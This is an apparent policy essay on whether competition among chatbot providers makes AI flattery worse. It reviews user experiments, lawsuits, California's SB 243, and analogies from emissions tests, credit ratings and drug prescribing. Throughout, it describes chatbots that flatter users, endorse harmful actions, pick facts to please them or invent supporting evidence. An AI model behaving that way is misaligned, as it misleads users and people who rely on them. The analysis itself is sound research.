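Neither subscriptions nor competition makes a provider pay for harm to people who are not its customers. Legal liability can if it is set at the right level, which is Choi and colleagues' condition.

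Flattery may cause some of this harm to others, although it most obviously harms the user. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) simulated users who talked first to a chatbot and then to another person, who assumed they were honest. After ten rounds of conversation with someone who had used a fully sycophantic chatbot, the listener's beliefs had shifted by about 10%. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them almost never became deluded, but they passed on 85 to 95% as much distortion as users who trusted it. Their views sounded moderate, so the listener had no reason to discount them.

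The simulation used idealized reasoners, not real people. Konigsberg also measures the distortion as an absolute difference in beliefs, which counts shifts toward the truth as well as away from it. The result is therefore only suggestive, but it is a reason to think that warning users might not be enough.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. The recipients ranged from Google and Microsoft to small makers of companion apps such as Nomi AI. The letter created no new law, but it has force because attorneys general can sue companies under existing state laws, including consumer protection laws.

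California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, creates new duties for operators of companion chatbots, whatever their size. They must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

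SB 243 does not prohibit flattery. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back, but legislators removed that provision. The law therefore addresses dangerous situations more directly than sycophancy, which is much harder to define in a statute.

Ichihashi and Kim's model suggests that the effect of a rule can depend on competition. They consider a legal limit on total time, which is far stricter than a reminder. In the example with ample time, a limit of 0.69 units would reduce a monopolist's addictiveness from 0.31 to zero, but would reduce two rivals' addictiveness only from 0.21 to 0.09, because they would still compete for the remaining time.

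Lawsuits can address conduct that no statute mentions. By late 2025, news reports cited by Konigsberg had linked at least fourteen deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits to chatbot delusions. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In December 2025, the estate of an 83-year-old woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoia of the son who killed her. The second case tests whether a provider is liable for harm to someone who was not using its chatbot.

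An earlier suit concerned Character.AI, a companion app, and a 14-year-old user who died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for some of the claims. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several others. A settlement makes companies pay but sets no precedent on their legal duties to users.

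### Small, foreign and open-weight providers

A law that applies to every provider may be harder to enforce against some of them, so the number of firms may still matter.

Small firms may have too little money to pay for the harm they do. Bankruptcy then caps their losses below the level that Choi and colleagues' condition requires, so they have reason to release riskier products. Injured people also have more trouble finding a lawyer to sue a company that cannot pay. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would pay for the harm and charge careless firms more.

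Having many firms also makes regulation harder. An attorney general's office that can run ten investigations a year could examine every leading provider annually, but would need a century to investigate a thousand companion apps. But regulators can instead put pressure on the few larger companies that the apps depend on. Most of the apps reach their users through Apple's and Google's app stores, and many run on models from a handful of developers.

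Italy's action against DeepSeek shows a limit of legal enforcement. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published its models' weights, so people could still download and run the models.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for legal rules. SB 243 applies to whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. If someone runs a model on a home computer, there may be no operator to regulate. A single developer that publishes its weights can create this problem, even in a highly concentrated market.

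## Whether users reward flattery

Competition gives providers a stronger reason to supply whatever makes users choose their chatbot. It should therefore increase flattery if users pick the chatbot that flatters them most, and reduce it if they prefer candor. Much of the disagreement about competition is over whether flattery wins more customers from rivals than it drives away, which is represented by the sign of k in the reputation condition.

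Several experiments from 2026 bear on this, and at first sight they contradict each other.

### When the alternative is a critic

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved.

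Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the affirming chatbot 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Yet talking to the affirming version in the live chat made them feel about 25% more in the right about their quarrel and 10% less willing to make amends.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their results support a somewhat narrower claim, because they compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral version. They note that people often took neutral replies as approval. Each participant also saw only one version instead of choosing between two, and saying they would come back is easier than doing so.

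In the live chat, the affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do. The experiment therefore suggests that users would like a chatbot less if it were much more critical than its rivals, which would make it harder for a new provider to compete by offering a candid chatbot. The experiment does not show that a provider would gain by flattering users more than chatbots already do.

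### When users can choose

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In the last, 500 participants described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it briefly with three unlabeled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. Participants then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to.

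Most participants (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Participants who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice the most objective.

This is a problem for the argument that reputation keeps providers honest. If people want to feel understood and don't expect better advice, they may not leave when they discover the flattery.

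Still, 45.4% chose one of the other two chatbots, so a candid rival could attract users. Suppose that each firm offers one style, that users divide as they did in this experiment, and that everyone who rejected the flattering chatbot would accept any candid one. Two firms would both flatter and get half the market each, because a firm that switched to candor would get only 45.4%. Three flattering firms would each have a third of the market, so one would gain by switching to candor. The other two would keep flattering and share the remaining 54.6%.

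In this example, the third firm gives users a candid option, but further firms do not help the majority who want flattery. A single firm could also serve both groups by letting users choose a style. The numbers come from three-exchange conversations about personal problems, so they are poor estimates of the size of any real market.

### When the alternative is an ordinary chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined what happens when a chatbot becomes more flattering than usual. They recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much to invest in a fund, how much money to share with a stranger and what tax a person owed.

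Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, or talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots before deciding. One was an ordinary version, and the other was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. Even the ordinary version favored the user's side, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the other version.

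Participants did not reward the extra flattery. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, which 65% wanted on average. They had some reason to choose carefully, because they knew the choice would take effect for one person in a hundred.

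The drop in repeat choice is only weak evidence that people disliked the extra flattery (p < 0.10). But the sample was large, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of almost zero. The experiment therefore nearly rules out any meaningful benefit to the provider, at least for decisions like these.

Participants cared more about which model they got than about praise. They were over 5 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o. A provider that wants to win customers may do better by improving its model than by adding praise.

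The chatbots' effect on decisions helps explain these preferences. People who had leaned in opposite directions and decided alone ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by about 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth, even though the chatbot favored the user's side. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

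The ordinary chatbot seems to have narrowed the gap by supplying information. On questions with a correct answer, it improved participants' accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version mentioned fewer facts, gave the right answer less often, and left the gap about as wide as it would have been without a chatbot. Users may have rated it lower because it gave them less information, not because they were tired of praise.

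Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the level of validation users like best, which they call a "bliss point." They did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so their experiment cannot show whether a more candid provider would gain or lose customers.

### A preferred level of flattery

Cheng and colleagues compared roughly the current level of affirmation with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the current level with a higher one. This difference makes the results easier to reconcile, since users could well prefer today's chatbots to both disapproving and more affirming ones.

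In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one of them with no special instructions, and had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. In separate automated tests, they measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong one. The table shows how much higher participants rated the other versions than the objective one, on five-point scales.

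| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Approval rises sharply from the objective version to the ordinary one and then levels off, while accuracy keeps falling. Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version, so they could easily have missed small differences among the last three versions.

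The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, so the objective version may have done worse because it sounded cold. But a provider may not win users just by making a candid chatbot warmer, because tone probably isn't the whole explanation. The sycophantic chatbot won the three-way choice even though all three had the same instructions about tone. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warmer style had no significant effect on people's willingness to return.

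Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that too much flattery can put people off. About 1,000 participants read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life and rated replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or moderately supportive replies and fell when the praise became excessive.

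The level of sycophancy users prefer also seems to depend on the subject. The decline was somewhat milder in some conflicts over personal relationships, where the most extreme replies even regained some perceived warmth. This fits the difference between wanting comfort after a quarrel and wanting help estimating a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity than the decisions they studied.

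If users have a preferred level of flattery, competition should push providers toward it, because customers will leave a provider that flatters too much or is much blunter than its rivals. A monopolist has more freedom to depart from that level in either direction, so whether competition improves matters depends partly on how much a monopolist would have flattered users.

The level of flattery users prefer is still high enough to make chatbots less accurate. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary version gave in to wrong answers far more often than the objective one. Users may also prefer more flattery from companion apps than from office assistants, so a market with many specialized apps could contain some very flattering ones even if the average chatbot were no worse than before.

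### After weeks of use

A single session may not show what keeps customers. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people were split into four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth used none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and that feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral one. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

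Participants dropped out at similar rates whichever chatbot they had. But the researchers paid a bonus to people who completed every session, so these rates are weak evidence of whether real customers would abandon a challenging chatbot.

A four-week trial of a related trait had different results. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that try to build a relationship with users, for example by joking, expressing emotion and talking about themselves. The 2,028 British participants liked moderate versions best. In the first session, they rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

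Providers that rely on first impressions may therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy relationship-seeking behavior later. But participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. If sycophancy works similarly, people might stay with a chatbot out of attachment even as they enjoy it less, and providers would be less likely to lose them to a rival.

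Ratings from real users also provide some evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines ratings that people gave their conversations with Claude. Conversations with the potential to undermine users' own judgment or control received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. This is only a correlation, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid conversation. But it is consistent with OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, in which users seemed to like the new version. A provider that trains heavily on such ratings could make its chatbot more flattering than is best for keeping customers in the long run.

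### Whether users notice

Users generally recognize flattery when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher on sycophancy than restrained ones, a very large difference. Participants in Yu and Rau's study also noticed when replies became more flattering.

People seem to have more trouble recognizing flattery when the quarrel is their own. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective," "fair" or "honest." Someone who mistakes agreement for impartial judgment has no reason to look for another provider.

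Competing chatbots can help users notice flattery by giving them answers to compare. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had discovered flattery by giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which criticized what ChatGPT had praised. Others had discovered it by submitting deliberately bad ideas or pretending to be someone else.

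Some users who noticed the sycophancy switched to a rival, but others wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to be more critical, or skipped over the compliments. Some people who were isolated or distressed wanted the affirmation. By a rough keyword count, about 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and related behavior, and about 10% was positive. People who post in such a forum are hardly typical users, but they show that sycophancy can drive some users away and keep others.

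Experience might also teach users to discount flattery while they keep using a chatbot. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between opposite-leaning people more among those who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, as one would expect if regular users had learned to allow for a chatbot's tendency to agree.

But allowing for flattery is difficult even in theory. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly logical user who starts out undecided about a claim. In each of 100 rounds, she says which way she is leaning and the chatbot reports one piece of evidence. Each honest piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In a sycophantic reply, the chatbot instead reports whatever best supports what she just said, even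 if it has to make it up.

If she trusts the chatbot completely, each report multiplies her odds in favor of the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of something false once misleading reports outnumber correct ones by twelve. When every reply is sycophantic, this happens in half of the simulated conversations.

A user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and keeps estimating how often, is much safer. But if between 10% and 50% of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, she is still more likely to become sure of a falsehood than she would be with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, her risk starts to fall because the pattern becomes obvious and she stops believing the replies. A chatbot that tells only the truth, but selects the facts that suit her, is harder to catch and misleads her more often than one that invents evidence.

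These simulations use invented numbers, but they suggest that competition would discourage crude flattery more than subtle flattery. A provider that loses customers over gushing praise could respond by making its chatbot's flattery less obvious. The simulated user also has only one source of information, and a second chatbot would help her only if it didn't also select facts to please her.

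## What happened in other industries when competition increased

Experiments on users show what people like, but not how firms respond when they compete for customers. Garages that inspect cars, agencies that rate bonds and doctors who prescribe drugs have faced similar pressure for decades, because customers who dislike their judgments can go elsewhere.

### Car inspections

One of the closest parallels comes from New York State, where private garages test cars for faults that cause pollution. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

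Drivers want to pass their emissions tests, and the garages that test them want their repair business, which for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee comes to more than $2,200 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A false pass mostly harms the people who breathe the exhaust.

Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail, this means that slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would have failed passes instead.

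This pattern alone would not prove much, because garages cluster in cities, where cars and drivers may differ. But at 442 of the facilities, a city government, university or other organization tests only its own vehicles and has no customers to lose. Pass rates there did not rise with the number of garages nearby, which makes the pattern more convincing.

The other comparison is between older and newer cars, because one way of cheating works better on older ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault data just before the test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car's computer has finished checking itself. The rules allow two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000, but only one on newer cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and that of newer cars by practically nothing,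 a difference that is hard to explain without cheating.

The first competitor raised a garage's pass rate about three times as much as the average competitor did, and pass rates stopped rising after about the sixth. New garages responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones, and Bennett, Pierce and colleagues describe them as leading a "race to the bottom." But a new garage with no competitor nearby was stricter than an established one, with a pass rate almost one percentage point lower. By these estimates, new garages are more lenient than established ones only when they have at least five competitors within two blocks, and the average garage had 1.6.

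Carmakers also seem to cheat more when they have more competition, according to a study of actual emissions described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. But three German carmakers also caused more pollution by cooperating. They coordinated to limit the size of the tank that holds exhaust-cleaning fluid, which saved trunk space.

### Credit ratings

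A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on ratings, but the borrower usually pays for them and would rather have a high grade than an accurate one. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business. A smaller competitor, Fitch, then increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

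*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew at different rates to examine how the older rating agencies responded. Where Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, S&P's ratings of firms were also higher, by an amount equivalent to moving one firm in five up a step, such as from A− to A. Adjusting for firms' finances and lasting differences between firms reduces the effect to one firm in nine and leaves it only weakly significant.

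The ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share of the ratings, one estimate found that firms S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safer investments. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Accounting figures predicted default equally well in both cases, so the difference did not arise because Fitch had grown in industries where default was hard to predict.

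Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition from Fitch reduced the future profits that had given the older agencies a reason to protect their reputations, as in Klein and Leffler's theory. They conclude that reputation works best when competition is modest.

This result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings*, also used Fitch's share to measure competition, but they found no relation between that share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved features of each industry. If they are right, something about the industries explains both Fitch's growth and the higher ratings. The evidence from credit ratings is therefore much weaker than the evidence from car inspections, which includes a comparison group that faced no competition.

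Evidence from government credit ratings suggests that the effect of competition depends on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share. They gave lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share, even though DBRS was relatively lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

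### Antibiotics in Taiwan

Many patients with a cold want an antibiotic, although most colds are viral and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Unnecessary use helps bacteria become resistant, which makes later infections harder to treat for everyone. *Health Care Competition and Antibiotic Use in Taiwan* (Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale, 2015) studied 21.5 million doctor visits by 200,000 patients between 1997 and 2005. Taiwan's public insurance sets doctors' fees, and patients pay less than $5 per visit, so doctors can do little to compete on price.

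A township with fairly low concentration (the 25th percentile of the HHI) typically had two more hospitals and 49 more clinics than one with fairly high concentration (the 75th percentile), and its doctors prescribed antibiotics 6.6% more often. The relationship was about as strong for changes within each township over time.

The association was two-thirds weaker in comparisons of visits to the same doctor in different townships, and more than 80% weaker in comparisons of patients with the same diagnosis. The second comparison may understate the effect, because some doctors choose a diagnosis to justify the prescription.

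In the same study, doubling the number of hospitals and clinics in a township was associated with a 0.5 to 1.4 percentage point increase in the share of visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription. With the number of providers held constant, doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics where providers differed more in size. Providers may therefore behave better in a market with one big provider and several small ones than in a market with the same number of equal-sized providers.

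Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale think doctors prescribe antibiotics to keep their patients. Patients who received an antibiotic were 4.3 percentage points more likely to see the same doctor on their next visit, and 14 points more likely if the doctor treated many coughs and colds.

*Antibiotic Regulation and Physician Ownership* (2023) examined more than 10 million visits for viral infections in Taiwan and found that patients who got antibiotics were less likely to return. Doctors who owned their practice or sold drugs themselves were more likely to prescribe antibiotics, and the number of doses rose with the profit margin. If these financial incentives explain the prescribing, they mattered more than any wish to please patients.

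Stricter rules also made a large difference. In February 2001 Taiwan began requiring more evidence of a bacterial infection before doctors could prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds, and it audited doctors who prescribed them often. Antibiotic use fell by 16% in 2002, and the relationship between competition and prescribing weakened by a little under half.

### Opioids in the United States

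Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can provide much of the same care as a general practitioner (GP). Between 2006 and 2018, 16 US states began to let them prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, without a doctor's involvement. In *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, Currie, Li and Schnell (2023) treat these laws as a sudden increase in competition for GPs. Their main estimates come from the 11 states that changed the law between 2009 and 2015.

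The average GP who prescribed opioids wrote 8.6% more opioid prescriptions a year. If patients had just moved from doctors to nurses, that number would have fallen. GPs also prescribed an opioid together with a type of sedative 12.7% more often, although official guidelines strongly advise against the combination. Nearly all the extra opioid prescriptions went to patients who had not received one in the previous six months.

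GPs' prescribing increased more in areas that already had many nurse practitioners per GP. Specialists who don't compete with nurse practitioners did not change their prescribing, and GPs did not prescribe more of the drugs the laws didn't affect. These patterns suggest that competition caused the increase.

Deaths from prescription opioids rose by about 10 per million people per year, or 22%. Currie and colleagues attribute much of this to the doctors' response, since nurse practitioners wrote only a small share of the extra prescriptions, but the laws may have affected deaths in other ways. They say differences in method fully explain why a 2020 law review article by McMichael reached the opposite conclusion, that doctors prescribed fewer opioids after such laws.

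Their explanation for the increase is a simple model. A doctor chooses how freely to prescribe, x, to make N(x) × u(x) as large as possible. N is the number of patients who come, and u is what each patient is worth to the doctor, counting both income and conscience. At the best level of prescribing,

N′(x)/N(x) = −u′(x)/u(x)

If the doctor prescribed slightly more, the number of patients would rise by the same percentage as the value of each patient to the doctor would fall.

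Suppose, with invented numbers, that x is the share of patients who get an opioid, N is 80 + 100x and u is 10 − 10x. The doctor does best by prescribing opioids to 10% of patients, and 90 patients come. Now a nurse practitioner opens nearby and takes away 30 patients, whatever the doctor prescribes, so N becomes 50 + 100x. If the doctor changed nothing, only 60 patients would come. The doctor now does best by prescribing to 25% of patients, which raises the number who come to 75.

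In the same model, competition reduces treatment if doctors want to do more than patients want. Cesarean sections are an example, because they save doctors time and pay well. In research that Currie and colleagues cite, the cesarean rate fell when states gave nurse-midwives more freedom to compete with obstetricians, and rose when hospitals bought doctors' practices. Competition moves doctors toward the wishes of patients who might switch doctors, whether or not those wishes are good for the patients.

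### Where competition raised quality

In 2006 England's National Health Service began letting patients choose from five hospitals and gave them information about quality and waiting times. It also began paying hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. Before that, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, local agencies bargained with hospitals over price, and doctors referred patients to whatever was available.

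*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) studied 162 hospitals before and after a reform that introduced choice, information and fixed prices together. Where patients had more realistic alternatives, they became less likely to die and had shorter stays, at the same cost. Because the three changes came together, the study can't show that choice alone would have saved lives. Currie and colleagues note that other research has found cases in which hospitals competed by supplying expensive and unnecessary care.

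Supermarkets are a simpler case because shoppers see at once when the milk has run out and can buy it elsewhere. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Matsa, which found that supermarkets with more competition kept more stock, and another study that found the same for car dealers. They also cite studies of factories and other retailers that found the opposite, so even easily visible quality does not always improve when competition increases.

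Competition also seems to have improved the work of stock analysts, according to a study that Becker and Milbourn mention. They point out that, unlike with credit ratings, the investors who use analysts' advice pay for it, at least indirectly, and soon find out whether it was right. A bond may not mature for ten or twenty years, so its rating can take much longer to test.

Ratings of insurance companies are the most surprising case where competition helped, because insurers still wanted good grades. A.M. Best was the only agency rating insurers until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that the ratings then became more informative, which Becker and Milbourn acknowledge, and that S&P applied stricter standards than A.M. Best.

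### Who sees the quality and who pays

In most of these cases, competition helped when customers could observe quality and were themselves harmed when it was poor. It did harm when customers wanted leniency and the consequences fell on someone else, or on the customers themselves much later.

| Case | What the customer can see | Who bears most of the cost of poor quality | Effect of more competition |
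|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket stock | Empty shelves | The shopper | Fuller shelves |
| English hospitals | Published information on quality | The patient | Fewer deaths |
| Stock analysts | Whether forecasts come true | The investor who pays | Better analysis |
| Car inspections | Whether the car passed | People who breathe the exhaust | More false passes |
| Antibiotics | Whether the doctor prescribed one | Patients with resistant infections | More prescriptions |
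| Opioids | Quick pain relief | The patient later on | More prescriptions and deaths |
| Company credit ratings | The grade | Investors | Higher and less accurate grades (disputed) |
| Insurer ratings | The grade | People who rely on the insurer | More informative grades |

Insurer ratings do not fit this pattern, probably because a strong insurer gains little from a high grade that weaker companies also get. It may pay a stricter agency for a grade that distinguishes it from them. This only works if other people see the grade and know that it is hard to get. Praise from a chatbot is usually private, and nobody else would take it as proof that an essay is good. A chatbot that issued certificates of skill might be different, since employers would soon learn to ignore a certificate that everyone received.

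Workplace safety is another exception. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* reports that firms under more competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries, even though the injuries are to workers and customers may never hear about them. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but only if they had strong competitors. Customers may therefore punish firms for harming other people if they learn about the harm and can buy elsewhere.

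The pattern is thus a tendency with exceptions, and someone who already knows the results can easily make it look neater than it is. For example, patients are poor judges of medical quality, and the hospital case fits the pattern largely because the government gave them information. The model of doctors' behavior explains more of the cases than the pattern does, because it is based on what customers who might leave want. Two of the main influences on what they want are whether they can see quality and whether they suffer the consequences of mistakes.

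There is less evidence about how the number of firms matters. The New York and Taiwan results both suggest that an extra competitor matters less when there are already many. The credit rating industry went from two strong agencies to three. Going from one chatbot provider to three might therefore affect behavior more than going from ten to twenty, for better or worse.

### Where chatbots fit

Debugging code resembles the supermarket case, because a programmer can quickly test a suggested fix and try another chatbot if it fails. Competition should therefore reduce flattery here. Hidden security flaws are an exception, because the program appears to work and its users suffer the damage later.

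Medical advice is somewhere in between. A wrong answer harms the user, who usually wants to get well but often can't tell whether the advice is sound. Competition could help if someone published reliable comparisons of chatbots' medical accuracy and users paid attention to them, as with English hospitals. But if a user has already decided that she needs an antibiotic, or that a lump is harmless, a chatbot provider has the same temptation as the doctors in Taiwan.

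Asking a chatbot about a quarrel with a partner looks more like the opioid case. Taking the user's side brings quick relief but harms the partner and, later, the user. No test shows who was right. Users in the experiments on personal problems tended to prefer a chatbot that took their side, so competition is unlikely to stop chatbots from doing it.

As with a car inspection, a customer who asks for help with a scam wants leniency, and the victims have no say. A customer who can keep trying needs only one lenient provider. Suppose each provider has an independent 5% chance of having safeguards weak enough to let a particular request through. The customer would then have a 14% chance of getting help with three providers and a 64% chance with twenty. The real increase would be smaller if many providers used the same model, because their refusals would not be independent.

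But chatbot providers have less to gain from helping swindlers than garages have from pleasing drivers. Nearly every driver wants to pass the test, while only a small share of chatbot users want help with a crime, so a provider loses little business by turning them away. Providers face more commercial pressure from ordinary users who get annoyed when a chatbot refuses a harmless request. A provider that relaxes its safeguards to keep those users may also help swindlers.

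### Where the comparisons break down

The clearest evidence that competition does harm comes from markets where prices are fixed and sellers have few ways to differ. Emissions tests vary little between garages except in the result, so leniency is one of the few things a garage can offer. Chatbot providers can also compete on price, speed and ability, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants cared more about the model than about extra flattery. Free chatbots are more like the fixed-price markets, because a provider can't easily lower a price that is already zero.

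Chatbot users can switch providers more easily than drivers or patients can. In New York, competitors had less effect the farther away they were, but someone with a phone can reach any chatbot equally easily. All else being equal, competition would therefore have stronger effects on chatbots, both good and bad. However, users may find it harder to leave a chatbot that remembers their past conversations.

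Chatbots can also adjust to each user much more precisely than garages adjusted to car owners. Competition raised garages' pass rate for ordinary cars but not for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch. A chatbot provider could learn which users leave when it contradicts them, then flatter those users and be candid with everyone else. The users it flatters might be the ones who most need correction.

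However, a provider may use one model for almost everything. A doctor can prescribe antibiotics freely and still be strict about surgery, but training that makes a model candid about code may also make it more candid about a user's marriage. Programmers and business customers would then protect other users without meaning to. The reverse could also happen, and a model that learned to flatter in personal conversations could flatter programmers when it reviews their code. Companion apps get less of this protection because their makers can add instructions that bring the flattery back.

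Models also change faster than garages or hospitals. A hospital's death rate over the past few years is a reasonable guide to next year's, but a provider may replace its model within months, and published tests of the old model are a poor guide to the new one. Providers therefore find it harder to earn a reputation for candor and easier to exploit one. Replacing a model also lets a provider correct a fault for every user at once, which no health service can do with its doctors.

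It is illegal for a garage to pass a car that should fail inspection, and in 2010 New York revoked the inspection licenses of 66 facilities and suspended those of 109 others. Competition made garages more lenient despite that risk. A provider whose chatbot flatters users by telling them they are right about a quarrel usually breaks no law, so keeping it honest depends more on its customers.

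## Whether smaller providers' models behave worse than larger ones'

Putting the same questions to large and small developers' models is a more direct test than a comparison with garages or doctors. In the broadest such test, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision from their experiment and which way the writer was leaning. Another model counted the points for and against that leaning in each reply. Every model gave more supporting than opposing points on average.

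Conlon and Schwardmann do not report averages by developer or test whether small developers' models are more sycophantic. Their chart has separate symbols for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but a single symbol for the other 14 companies, which include Meta and much smaller firms. In about 27% of cases, the rating model found no points on either side. Conlon and Schwardmann counted those replies as evenly balanced, which pulls all the scores toward 50% and may hide some differences.

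The survey is more informative about change over time. Since 2024 the share of supporting points has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.77). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 2 points a year to a rise of a little over 1. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell sharply in 2025 and 2026, so if competition were quickly making models more flattering, we should have seen some sign of it. But the effect could be slower, or better training could have canceled it out.

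### Why the rankings disagree

Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments found that users like affirmation, also tested 11 models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. They counted the replies that explicitly endorsed what the user had done, as a share of those that took a clear position.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than human advisers did. They also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 quarrels in which Reddit readers had blamed the user. In a third set, of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. These figures are averages across all the models, so they show how common flattery is but are little help in judging whether it depends on the developer's size.

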